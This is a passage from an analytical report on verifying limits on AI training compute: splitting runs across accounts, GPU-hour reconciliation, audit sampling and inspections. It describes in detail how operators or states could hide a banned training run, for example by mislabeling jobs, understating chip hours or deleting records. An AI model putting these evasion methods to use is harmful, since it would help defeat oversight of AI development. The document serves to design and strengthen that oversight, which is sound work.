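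These sums are close to the cost of the banned run, which would be $96,000 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. The comparison is imperfect, since the thieves mainly wanted access to finished models. To train a model, they would have needed 2,000 connected chips that nobody else was using, and the provider would probably have asked the account holder about so large an order. If inspectors found a suspicious run in a tenant's account, the tenant could still claim that someone had stolen its password. Inspectors could then ask whether the tenant had disputed the bill at the time.

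Poor separation between tenants could also, in principle, make a record wrong about who used the machines, even if it is correct about the machines themselves. At one provider, Nanos and colleagues ran programs on one tenant's machines from another tenant's account. They controlled both accounts, and the provider later fixed the fault. Such errors matter less for large training runs than for small jobs, because a tenant would soon notice if a neighbor used 2,000 of its chips for twelve days. Poor separation may matter more to governments deciding whether to allow inspections. The monitoring system mentioned earlier exposed data about banks, telecom companies and a national intelligence agency, and states may hesitate to let inspectors copy such records.

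### One training run divided among accounts

A developer could also deliberately split a training run across several accounts, so that each account's share is too small to attract attention. Banks call the equivalent practice with payments "structuring". *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes two ways to divide a run. The accounts can work in sequence, each continuing from the partly trained model left by the previous one, or they can train at the same time and exchange updates. The developer might also disguise the work as something other than training.

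Their method of detection rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers are able to train a leading model.
- Providers can measure each customer's hardware, hours, energy use and network traffic without looking at code or data.
- Providers can establish who their customers are.
- Providers report large workloads to one another or to a central body, if necessary with code numbers in place of names.
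- Developers want to finish training in a reasonable time, at most about 18 months.

The first of the method's two stages picks out workloads that could be training by comparing three quantities with fixed limits: the total number of operations, the number per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A workload above all three limits counts as training, and one above one or two counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24, so that the pieces of a divided run still show up. Developers can do little to disguise training at this stage, because they can add fake activity but cannot remove the computing that training needs.

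In the second stage, the regulator adds up each customer's suspicious workloads that ran one after another. It also adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If a combined total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined rate is high enough to reach it within three or four years, the regulator puts the customer on a list for inspection.

Suppose a customer split the twelve-day run across twelve accounts, using one per day. Each account would use 48,000 GPU-hours, or about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP at half speed, well below the treaty's ban at 10^24. The twelve accounts together would use just over 10^24. If the provider knew that they all belonged to one customer, it could detect the run by adding up their use.

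Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably both feasible and practical. They identify one way it could fail, which is if a customer trains a model in separate parts that exchange almost no data until the end. Researchers had already cut the traffic between sites by a factor of about 500, but only for small models on four servers. Seferis and Fist based their conclusion on reasoning through scenarios and did not test the method on real or simulated customers.

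The method was designed for thresholds around 10^26 FLOP, and a much lower limit changes the result. To reach 10^26 in three years, a developer needs about 2,100 H100s at half speed. Few customers rent that many, so a regulator could inspect them all. Reaching 10^24 in three years takes only about 21 H100s, or three servers. Each of the twelve accounts above would exceed that rate on its own, but so would many university groups and small companies, too many to inspect. The regulator would have to rely on the combined totals, whose accuracy depends on how well it knows who owns each account.

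### Which assumptions a hostile state would break

Seferis and Fist consider a developer that hides from its provider and its government. Most of their assumptions fail if the government itself is organizing the violation.

Customer identification is probably the easiest check for a state to defeat. Providers check identity against passports, company registers and tax numbers, all of which come from governments. A state could create twelve unconnected companies with authentic papers, and a careful provider abroad would find nothing wrong with any of them. If the provider is in the same country, the state can instead order it to change its measurements or leave certain workloads out of its reports.

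Seferis and Fist acknowledge that reporting to a central body is mainly a political problem, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree to it. An agreement could make reporting compulsory, but a state that intended to cheat would still choose what to report.

The number of providers is uncertain even without a hostile state. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 GPU cloud providers and tracked 209. Perhaps fewer than ten of them could train a frontier model, but many more could probably supply a much smaller run of 560,000 GPU-hours. A state could also use a government data center that has no customers and appears on no list of providers.

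The assumption about time looks safer, since governments also want results quickly, but it depends on other developers continuing to make progress. Seferis and Fist regard a run that takes three years or more as effectively harmless because other developers will have moved far ahead by then. If an agreement stopped everyone from training larger models, a slow, secret run could still produce the most capable model in the world.

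The method therefore suits inspections of a private company in a country whose government enforces the agreement. When inspecting a state, inspectors could use customer records to find contradictions, but they would need a count of the chips and their hours of use that does not depend on customers' stated identities.

### Identification and record-keeping rules in December 2026

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs like those of banks. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, a law firm's summary, explains that providers would verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain transactions involving large AI models. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws,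 lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The rule rested partly on the October 2023 executive order that lapsed in January 2025. It would not have required providers to verify American customers, which Heim and colleagues wanted for those who rent computing on the largest scale.

Policy has since moved toward export controls. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Department of Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). In November the department issued a regulation to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing, and Kurland (2026) led a discussion of it in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026) reports that certain cloud operations now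 require a license. A provider can hardly tell whether it needs a license without knowing who its customer is, and US export rules generally require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years. The regulation should therefore lead providers to keep better customer records, at least for the transactions it covers.

The European Union's AI Act places its duties mainly on those who develop, sell or use AI systems, not on companies that only rent out chips. Data-center operators have a separate duty to report on energy. Heim and colleagues note that this duty applies to data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, roughly 50 H100 servers, and covers power use, data traffic and the amount of data stored. Such reports could help inspectors check a facility as a whole, but they do not identify tenants.

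Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, and Chinese cloud companies register domestic customers under their real names. A company would still have to hold its network logs from the twelve-day run if inspectors arrived within six months. However, the law covers network operation and security incidents, and a company could comply without recording GPU-hours.

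## Accounting for every GPU-hour

Because a state can invent customers, inspectors need a check that works without knowing who the customers are. The simplest is to add up all the uses in a facility's records and compare the total with the computing time its chips had available. This is reconciliation, and it rests on one equation:

chips × hours = recorded jobs + idle time + faults and maintenance + residual

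The residual is the time left over once inspectors have filled in every other term. Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting works this way.

A site with 100,000 H100s would have had 216 million GPU-hours available over the 90 days under review (100,000 × 24 × 90). The invented figures below show how the operator might account for them. The last column gives the FLOP the chips could have performed in those hours if training at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak.

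| Term | GPU-hours | Share | Main supporting records | FLOP if used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded jobs | 190.1 million | 88% | Job records, invoices | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Idle time | 8.6 million | 4% | Telemetry, the job queue | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Faults and maintenance | 6.5 million | 3% | Node-failure events, repair tickets | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Residual | 10.8 million | 5% | None | 1.5 × 10^25 |

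Even if only 5 percent of GPU-hours are unaccounted for, they are enough for a run about 15 times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The idle time would allow a run 12 times the limit, and the repair time would allow a run nine times the limit. An operator with something to hide would probably prefer to report the hours as idle or under repair, since inspectors would be likely to ask about unexplained hours.

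### Chips and hours in service

The left side of the equation comes from the inventory, which lists every chip's serial number and the dates it entered and left service. Inspectors can compare the inventory with the manufacturer's invoices, delivery notes and a physical count.

An operator can hide computation by understating the available GPU-hours. Suppose 5,000 of the chips started work on day 30, but the inventory shows them in service only from day 60. The 3.6 million GPU-hours in between are missing from both sides of the equation, so it still balances, yet the chips could have performed 5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. Inspectors therefore need evidence of when each rack first had power, as well as when it arrived.

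Large sites often have several kinds of chip, which do different amounts of work in an hour. A common solution is to convert all GPU-hours to "H100-equivalents". By rated 16-bit speed, an A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100. But the right ratio depends on the work, because memory speed often matters more for producing text than for training. Nvidia's H20, for example, has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, so a ratio based on arithmetic speed can undervalue it for producing text.

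Inspectors can avoid much of this problem by reconciling each type of chip separately in GPU-hours and converting only the residual to FLOP. If half of the 100,000 chips were A100s, a residual of 10.8 million GPU-hours would equal 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP if all those hours were on the H100s, but only 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP if they were all on the A100s.

### Recorded jobs

Slurm's reporting command, sreport, divides a cluster's time into allocated, idle, down and a few other categories. Inspectors can start with these totals, but they should not treat allocated time as the amount of recorded work. According to the manual page that Ubuntu distributes for an older version of Slurm, a server counts as allocated if it has an active job or an active reservation, which is a block of machines that an administrator sets aside. An administrator could reserve 250 servers and run unrecorded work on them, and the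 time would still appear as allocated.

Building a timeline for each chip from individual job records is safer than relying on total GPU-hours. If two records list the same chip for the same hour, the inspector counts the hour once and asks why the records overlap. Unlike a total, the timeline also shows which hours on each chip are unexplained.

An operator could also hide other work inside a genuine job, for example by recording twice the hours that a declared training run needed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes two ways to measure training compute, one based on hardware and one on parameters, and inspectors can check each against the other. The hardware approach converts GPU-hours to FLOP, as above. The parameter approach usually relies on a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data.

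DeepSeek's V3 model shows how inspectors can check GPU-hours against training compute. The company reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens and using 37 billion parameters for each, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It also reported 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, whose arithmetic speed matches the H100's. Together, these figures imply that the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak, which is believable. If the job records for such a run came to 5 million GPU-hours, inspectors would want to know how the other 2.2 million were used, since they are enough for about three times the treaty's limit. The check depends on knowing the true size of the model and its training data, so inspectors would need evidence of both beyond the operator's own statements.

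### Idle time

Chips sit idle for ordinary reasons. Operators keep spares ready to replace broken machines, and a job that needs 600 servers cannot start when only 500 are free. Slurm has a separate category, "planned", for time when machines sat idle because the queued jobs were too large or too long to start. If machines sat idle while the queue held jobs that would have fitted, the operator should have to explain why those jobs did not start.

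Inspectors have another reason to ask about idle hours, which is that they are valuable. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 8.6 million idle hours in the example would be worth about $17 million. A commercial operator would usually try to sell them, although a government might not care about the lost revenue.

Inspectors have no standard idle rate against which to judge an operator's claim that chips sat idle. One site's report in *sreport syntax for TRES/GPU usage*, a thread on a mailing list for Slurm users, shows its GPUs allocated for 50.4 percent of a period of more than 13 months and down for 3.6 percent. The remaining 46 percent was a mix of idle time, reservations and planned maintenance. At the same rates, a 100,000-chip site would have nearly 100 million GPU-hours in that remainder over 90 days, and its operator could point to real clusters that looked no busier.

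Chips can also be inactive while a job holds them. Lei and colleagues found that in longer jobs, a program was loaded but doing almost nothing for 15 percent of the time, in addition to the time when no program was loaded. The job records cover all of these hours, so they do not appear as idle or residual. In principle, an administrator could run a second program in the gaps.

The scheduler's records cannot show whether an unallocated chip was inactive. Inspectors would have to look at power use, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores how to check an operator's declarations against the electric current each chip draws. An agreement could also require operators to disconnect machines they expect to leave unused for more than a few days, because inspectors can confirm that a rack has no power much more easily than they can confirm that a powered rack did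 nothing.

### Faults and maintenance

Slurm can record when a server went down and the administrator's stated reason. For a real fault, the operator should also have a repair ticket, messages to the vendor and, if a part failed, a record of the replacement's delivery. Slurm has separate deletion settings for jobs and for these events, so a site may keep its job records for a year but its fault events for only a month. Inspectors reviewing the past 90 days would then find complete job records but no Slurm fault events from roughly the first 60 days. An agreement should set the same minimum retention period for both.

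Published failure rates help show how much repair time is plausible. *MoFa* (2025), which models the speed of large training runs, cites Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, the 100,000-chip site would have about 4,300 failures in 90 days. If each took an eight-chip server out of service for a full day, the site would lose 0.8 million GPU-hours, or 0.4 percent of the time available.

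The operator in the example claimed 6.5 million GPU-hours. Failures alone would account for that only if each failed server stayed out of service for nearly eight days. Meta's rate counts only failures that interrupted one training run, so it may understate the total. Slow deliveries or a large planned upgrade could also explain the figure, but either should have left plenty of paperwork.

Faults inside a running job are harder to judge. In most large training runs, all the chips work in step, so one broken chip can stop the rest until the software recovers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a paper by engineers at Meta and elsewhere, reports that runs on roughly 100,000 chips spent 44 percent of their time on effective training. A new method raised the figure to 80 percent by letting unaffected groups of chips continue. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at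 ByteDance* (2025) reports 97 percent for a three-month job on 9,600 chips.

A dishonest operator could exploit this range. Suppose it declares a 90-day run with 44 percent effective training time, but uses the better software and reaches 80 percent. It could finish the declared run in 50 days and use the whole cluster for something else during the other 40, all under the same job record. The program's output, with the time of each training step and restart, would be the best evidence against this. Inspectors should also check that the operator has not counted these stoppages again as repairs, since the job record already covers them.

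### How small the residual has to be

The largest residual inspectors can accept is the FLOP limit divided by the FLOP one GPU-hour could deliver. The calculation below is for the 100,000-chip site over 90 days.

| Limit on a training run | At 40% of 16-bit peak | At full 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.33% (702,000 GPU-hours) | 0.065% (140,000 GPU-hours) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3% (7.0 million) | 0.65% (1.4 million) |
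| 10^26 FLOP | 33% (70 million) | 6.5% (14 million) |

With a limit of 10^26, the operator could leave 5 percent of GPU-hours unexplained, even on the most cautious assumption about speed. With a limit of 10^24, the operator would have to explain at least 99.67 percent of them. At a site with 10,000 chips, the percentage that could go unexplained would be ten times larger under each limit.

Ordinary record-keeping may not be accurate enough for the lower limit. In the mailing-list example, Slurm's report covered 99.86 percent of the processors' time. Even if inspectors accepted every entry, a gap of 0.14 percent at the 100,000-chip site would leave about 300,000 GPU-hours unaccounted for. At 40 percent of peak, that is 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than two-fifths of the treaty's limit.

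A mislabeled run could go undetected even if the residual were zero. The recorded jobs total 190 million GPU-hours, and a 10^24 run would take up only 0.37 percent of them. Inspectors should therefore compare the limit with the sum of the residual, the unsupported idle and repair time, and the doubtful jobs.

Shorter reporting periods do not relax the requirement, because a developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it in the next period. Over two weeks the site has 33.6 million GPU-hours available, so the limit of 702,000 is 2.1 percent of the total. But a developer who used 0.33 percent of the time in each period would reach the limit in about 90 days. Inspectors therefore have to add up the residuals over time, and across sites if the operator has several.

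The distribution of the unexplained hours also matters. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5 percent residual could mean that 5,000 connected chips had no records for 90 days, which would be alarming, or that each chip was missing 72 minutes of records per day. Those minutes are nearly useless for a large run if they fall at random, a few at a time. But if all 100,000 chips have no records for the same 72 minutes every night, they could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in six nights. Inspectors could tolerate a somewhat larger residual if the timelines showed only short, scattered gaps.

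### Which hours belong to a training run

Inspectors also need a rule for which jobs to add together. DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3 covered only the official training and left out earlier research and experiments. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) use V3 to show how much the total depends on what a developer includes. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, meant to make the standards harder to game and consistent across companies and countries. Among other things, developers would count everything by default, give itemized reports that an auditor can check, and make reasonable estimates when they lack exact figures.

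*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies several loopholes that counting every GPU-hour would help address. A developer can fine-tune or enlarge an existing model, train a new model on the outputs of an old one (distillation), or improve results by using more computing for each answer. In distillation, the old model's work appears in the job records as inference, so an inspector who added up only the jobs marked "training" would miss it.

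The principles also aim not to discourage developers from reducing risks. If safety tests counted against a developer's allowance, the developer would have a reason to run fewer of them. But exempting them would give developers a reason to label other work as safety testing. A treaty could exempt a fixed, modest number of GPU-hours for tests and count anything above that, which would at least limit how much work developers could hide by mislabeling it.

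### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed regular reconciliation for leading AI companies. They want to slow the development of more capable AI, which they call pacing, by limiting the share of computing used for it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should regularly report how they use their computing and have outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the computing they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no computing they can't see.

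*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all the GPU-hours it uses, with the chip type and time window for each workload. The other fields depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Who is responsible | What else the company logs |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
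| Inference for customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the results feed into training |
| Inference inside the company | Access key | Model, tokens, transcript, and links to research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript, and a link to the work it monitors |

The company would not log transcripts for work under zero data retention, but it would still log far more than Slurm does. The links between jobs would be especially useful to treaty inspectors, who could follow them to find the separate pieces of one training run.

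The company then converts its chips to a common unit, sorts the work and estimates idle time. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64 percent of computing goes to research that makes models more capable. Serving customers takes 19 percent, and 2 percent both serves customers and feeds back into training. Programs that check for misuse take 4 percent, and other research takes 4 percent. The remaining 7 percent is idle, which includes spares, downtime and new racks.

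Those shares add up to 100 percent, with no line for unexplained hours. If a company estimates idle time by subtracting its logged work from the total, it will count every unexplained hour as idle. For an arms-control inspection, the operator would have to measure idle time separately and report unexplained hours on their own line.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would give the overall split, the method, the chip-conversion ratios, the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the work the company says does not advance capabilities. The conversion ratios need scrutiny because a company that does its research on its newest chips could make that research look smaller by undervaluing those chips. At first, the report would be part of the safety framework that companies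 publish under California's SB 53. Later, it would move to financial disclosures or another channel with real penalties for false statements.

Sorting the work may be the hardest part. The group's earlier *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that regulators will struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research, since most projects are probably a mixture. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that matters, and would ignore activities that use little computing. Treaty inspectors could likewise treat any large job as training until the operator shows otherwise. Ignoring small activities would need care, because under a 10^24 limit a banned run is a small activity at a large site.

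### Could audits hold the error to 6 percent?

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They describe seven attacks on the method and worry most about two that can happen without anyone plainly lying. In one, a company gets work done on computing outside the audit, for example by having another firm generate training data and send it back. In the other, the company classifies capabilities research as something else. The first attack makes the left side of the reconciliation equation too small, while the second mislabels a job but leaves the equation balanced.

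Leicht (2026), who is not part of the group, reaches a similar view in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Limits on the share of computing are attractive because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he thinks they would be fairly easy to game.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure to cheat. They base this figure on reasoning about possible attacks, not a trial audit. They published quickly, and in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

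If the figure is right, it may be accurate enough for the cap they discuss, which would limit capabilities work to 15 percent of a company's computing. An error of 6 percentage points entirely in the company's favor would put the true share at 21 percent, still far below the 66 percent in their example of a company that is not slowing down.

An error of 6 percent is much too large for a limit on individual training runs. At the 100,000-chip site, it would amount to 13 million GPU-hours in 90 days. At 40 percent of peak, that is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. For a company with a million H100s, it would be 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above even California's threshold. To rule out a single run of 10^24 FLOP, the error would have to be nearly 20 times smaller at the site and nearly 200 times smaller at the company.

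*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that totals of this kind are the wrong thing to verify when the parties are hostile states. Its author expects that neither a model's total training FLOP nor the split between training and inference would be enough to rule out secret development, and wants tamper-resistant evidence of each individual workload. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system of that kind, in which network devices capture evidence of what ran and trusted computers repeat some of the work. Physical monitoring, resource accounting and memory wiping make it harder to run anything else. Such a system could reduce the error much further than bookkeeping can, but only for work done after it is installed.

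## Choosing which records to examine

Reconciliation cannot expose a banned run recorded under a false label, so inspectors also have to examine the code and files behind individual entries and talk to the people who did the work. That could easily take a day or more per job, and the Kalos cluster alone ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months. Inspectors therefore have to choose a sample, and they need to know how likely it is to include a false entry.

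### Starting from a record or from a chip

Financial auditors have the same problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, a company that presents accounts claims, among other things, that the recorded transactions occurred and that none are missing. An existence test checks the first claim, and a completeness test checks the second.

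For an existence test, the inspector might pick job 704211 from the list and ask for evidence that 2,000 chips spent twelve days on the work described. This test cannot reveal a deleted job, however many entries the inspector picks, because a deleted job is not on the list. *AS 2315*, PCAOB's standard on sampling, similarly explains that financial auditors who sample recorded items cannot detect omitted ones, so they have to sample from a source that includes them. For example, they can look for sales missing from the books by starting from shipping documents.

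The equivalent source in a data center is the chips. To test completeness, the inspector draws a random serial number from the verified inventory and a random moment, such as 03:12 on November 7, and asks what that chip was doing. The deleted run still occupied chips, so the inspector may draw one of them at a time when the run was using it. The operator then has to produce a job record, claim that the chip was idle or under repair, or admit that it has no explanation.

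A computer can check every chip's timeline against the job list, so inspectors do not need a sample to find gaps. Under AS 1105, one case for examining every item is when auditors can automate the procedure. But an operator that deletes a run will probably enter the hours as idle time or repairs, which leaves no gap. Sampling helps with the slower work of checking whether those entries are true. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample from all chip time, including the hours that the operator lists as idle.

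### How many draws are enough

Suppose the operator has given a false explanation for a share f of all chip time. One random draw misses that share with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. So:

chance of catching at least one false explanation = 1 − (1 − f)^n

To have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one false record, inspectors need 299 draws if 1 percent of chip time is falsely recorded, and 59 if 5 percent is. The formula does not include the facility's size, but a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of chip time at a larger site, so inspectors need more draws to find it.

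| Facility and period | Falsely explained GPU-hours | Share of chip time | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, 30 days | 576,000 (the twelve-day run) | 8% | 36 |
| 100,000 chips, 90 days | 576,000 | 0.27% | about 1,120 |
| 100,000 chips, 90 days | 140,000 (a 10^24 FLOP run at full 8-bit speed) | 0.065% | about 4,600 |

A small team could investigate 36 draws in a few weeks. It could not investigate 4,600 with the same care.

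The operator must not be able to predict which records inspectors will examine. Inspectors should copy the records before choosing which chips and moments to check, or the operator could prepare convincing evidence for just those. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that follows the same order and samples at random from records the operator has already committed to.

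The formula also helps in judging proposals with a fixed sample size. Each two-week report that Dean and Larsen propose would cover about 30 projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computing each project used. If 5 percent of the computing listed as non-capabilities work was mislabeled, 30 draws would have a 79 percent chance of including some of it. At 1 percent, the chance would be only 26 percent. Over six reports in a row, it would rise to 84 percent if the company kept mislabeling the same share. The method is therefore better at catching mislabeling that continues across reports than mislabeling that happens only briefly.

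### Why to sample GPU-hours instead of records

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors usually start from a list of items, such as containers of uranium. IAEA (1982), a manual on the statistics of inspections, gives a formula for how many items to check:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items on the list, d is the number of false items, n is the number of items the inspectors have to check, and β is the risk they will accept of missing every false item. With 10,000 job records and β = 0.05, n depends heavily on d.

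| False records among 10,000 | Records to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 295 |
| 5 | about 4,500 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The formula is a good approximation. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to nuclear inspections.

The IAEA manual assumes that a cheating operator will falsify as few items as possible, each by as much as possible. It calculates d by dividing the amount of material that inspectors want to be able to detect by the average amount per item. This works tolerably well in nuclear inspections because inspectors group similar items. The sampling plans assume that all items in a group have the same mass, and *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the masses differ. Jobs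 vary in size far more than containers do. The median job in the Acme clusters lasted two minutes, while the banned run could be a single entry of 576,000 GPU-hours. In that case, inspectors who picked entries at random would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000.

Accountants solve this by sampling units of money instead of records. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a help page for audit software, gives an example with five records worth $11.75. The software treats them as 1,175 cents and draws cents at random. It draws cents 399 and 1,007, which belong to the second and fifth records, so the auditor examines those two. On each draw, the fifth record, worth $5.50, has a 47 percent chance of selection, while the second, worth 75 cents, has a 6 percent chance.

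Inspectors can do the same with GPU-hours by drawing a random chip and moment. At the 10,000-chip facility, the banned run fills 8 percent of the chip time, so 36 of these draws are as likely to find it as 9,500 draws that ignore GPU-hours. Splitting the run into a thousand small jobs would not make a draw less likely to land on it, since the pieces together would still fill 8 percent of the chip time.

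Inspectors can examine all of the largest jobs rather than a random sample. The PCAOB sampling standard has auditors consider examining individually any item that could by itself contain an unacceptable error. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, those items are the jobs above 140,000 GPU-hours, since a smaller job could not reach the limit even at full 8-bit speed. The 10,000-chip facility can run at most 51 such jobs in 30 days. After examining them, inspectors could sample the remaining chip time to look for runs that someone had split into smaller jobs.

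### When a false record looks genuine

These numbers hold only if inspectors recognize every false record they examine. If they recognize one with probability r, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − rf)^n. If 1 percent of chip time is false and r is 50 percent, the 299 draws give a 78 percent chance instead of 95 percent, and inspectors need 598 draws to get back to 95 percent.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because it treats each examination as independent. An operator would probably use one disguise for the whole run, and inspectors who fell for it once would probably fall for it again. In the 36-draw example, the chance of detection would then drop to about 48 percent, and no number of extra draws could raise it above 50 percent. The PCAOB likewise warns that an auditor who fails to recognize errors can examine every item and still miss them. Once inspectors have enough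 draws to be fairly sure of hitting a large run, they should spend any extra time examining each draw more thoroughly.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies similar mathematics to checking whether a provider fine-tuned a model as promised. It proposes that customers verify a sample of blocks from the computation. If the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten, the chance of detection is about 65 percent. Recognizing tampering should be easier here than in an inspection, because customers can test the computation itself. Inspectors who arrive weeks later with a list of jobs have no comparably reliable test, and there seems to be no published trial of how often they would recognize a disguised job.

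### What happens to a selected record

Suppose a draw lands on job 704211, "chat-inference". Inspectors would ask for everything that the job should have left behind.

| Request | If the job served a chatbot | If it trained a model |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Loads a finished model and answers requests | Measures errors and updates the parameters |
| Configuration | Model name, number of copies | Training data, batch size, size of each update |
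| Saved model files | One finished model, unchanged | A series of partly trained versions |
| Output | Counts of requests and text produced | Numbered training steps and error figures |
| Interview with the staff | Customers, busy hours, outages | Restarts, changes to the data, reasons for stopping |

Wasil and colleagues list similar methods for inspecting AI developers: interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code reviews. Inspectors would then compare the answers with other evidence, such as invoices, power readings and network data. They might also rerun part of the work.

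Under the auditing standard AS 1105, evidence from an independent source is generally more reliable than a company's own, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than what they get secondhand. Inspectors should therefore copy files from the storage system themselves rather than accept a folder the operator has prepared. Under the same standard, interviews with a company's staff are never sufficient on their own, but they can help if inspectors question several engineers separately about details missing from the records, such as why a particular job stopped on November 14. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to work mainly by exposing inconsistencies, so their success depends on how well staff involved in a deception can lie.

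An operator could also hand over harmless code instead of the program that ran. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved research problems includes how to test for code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

Inspectors also need to trace a selected job to the jobs connected with it. If a developer has divided a run in the way Seferis and Fist describe, each piece may look too small to matter. When a job begins by loading a partly trained model, the inspectors ask which job wrote that file, and they repeat the question until they reach the start of the run. They then add up the GPU-hours for all these jobs and compare the total with the limit.

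Some of the evidence will often be gone, because developers delete old files to free up storage. The AUASB, which sets Australia's auditing standards, requires auditors to count a selected item as misstated if they cannot test it in any suitable way. Under the PCAOB's more lenient rule, auditors need not pursue the item if counting it as misstated would leave their conclusion unchanged. Otherwise they should consider other ways to test it. In either case, they should consider what its absence implies about the company's honesty.

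Neither rule transfers easily. If 2 percent of honest jobs had lost their files, 299 draws would turn up about six unsupported records, and the strict rule would make an innocent operator look guilty. A lenient rule would reward an operator for deleting evidence. An agreement could reduce the problem by requiring operators to keep the code, configuration and final model file of every job above a certain size. For the remaining cases, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends that both sides agree in advance on a series of steps that require increasing disclosure and end in a finding of either technical error or malice. It also recommends advance testing to learn what typically causes false alarms.

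Under the IAEA manual, a single false item counts as detection. Inspectors may then check every item in the group or let the facility correct its records before another visit, but most likely they will estimate how much material the error affects. Random draws allow a similar estimate for computing. If three of 300 draws at the 100,000-chip site proved false, the best estimate would be that 1 percent of chip time was falsely recorded, or 2.2 million GPU-hours over 90 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, that is enough for about three runs at the treaty's limit. Inspectors should also examine entries that look odd, but leave them out of the estimate because they did not choose them at random.

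### Protecting trade secrets and tenants' data

A selected record can lead inspectors to unreleased models, valuable code and customers' private conversations. An inspector who copied a model file could give a rival state everything the training run had produced. Sampling limits the exposure somewhat, since 299 draws expose at most 299 jobs and whatever is connected to them. The operator can also list tenants by number instead of by name, and identify only those whose jobs the inspectors draw. A tenant that rents bare metal could then show its code to the inspectors without the operator seeing it.

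The simplest way to protect the code itself is a reading room, where inspectors work on the operator's premises, on computers with no outside connection, and leave with only the answers to questions both sides agreed on in advance. This needs no new technology, but each side has to trust the other's equipment and door searches.

Another option is to let an outside body see all the records and publish only its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic considers some information about computing and training too commercially sensitive to publish, so the evaluators study it and report their evidence and reasoning. They should hold no equity in the company. This is probably the closest existing model for a confidential review of workload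 records, but Anthropic chose to take part, and rival governments would find it much harder to agree on a reviewer.

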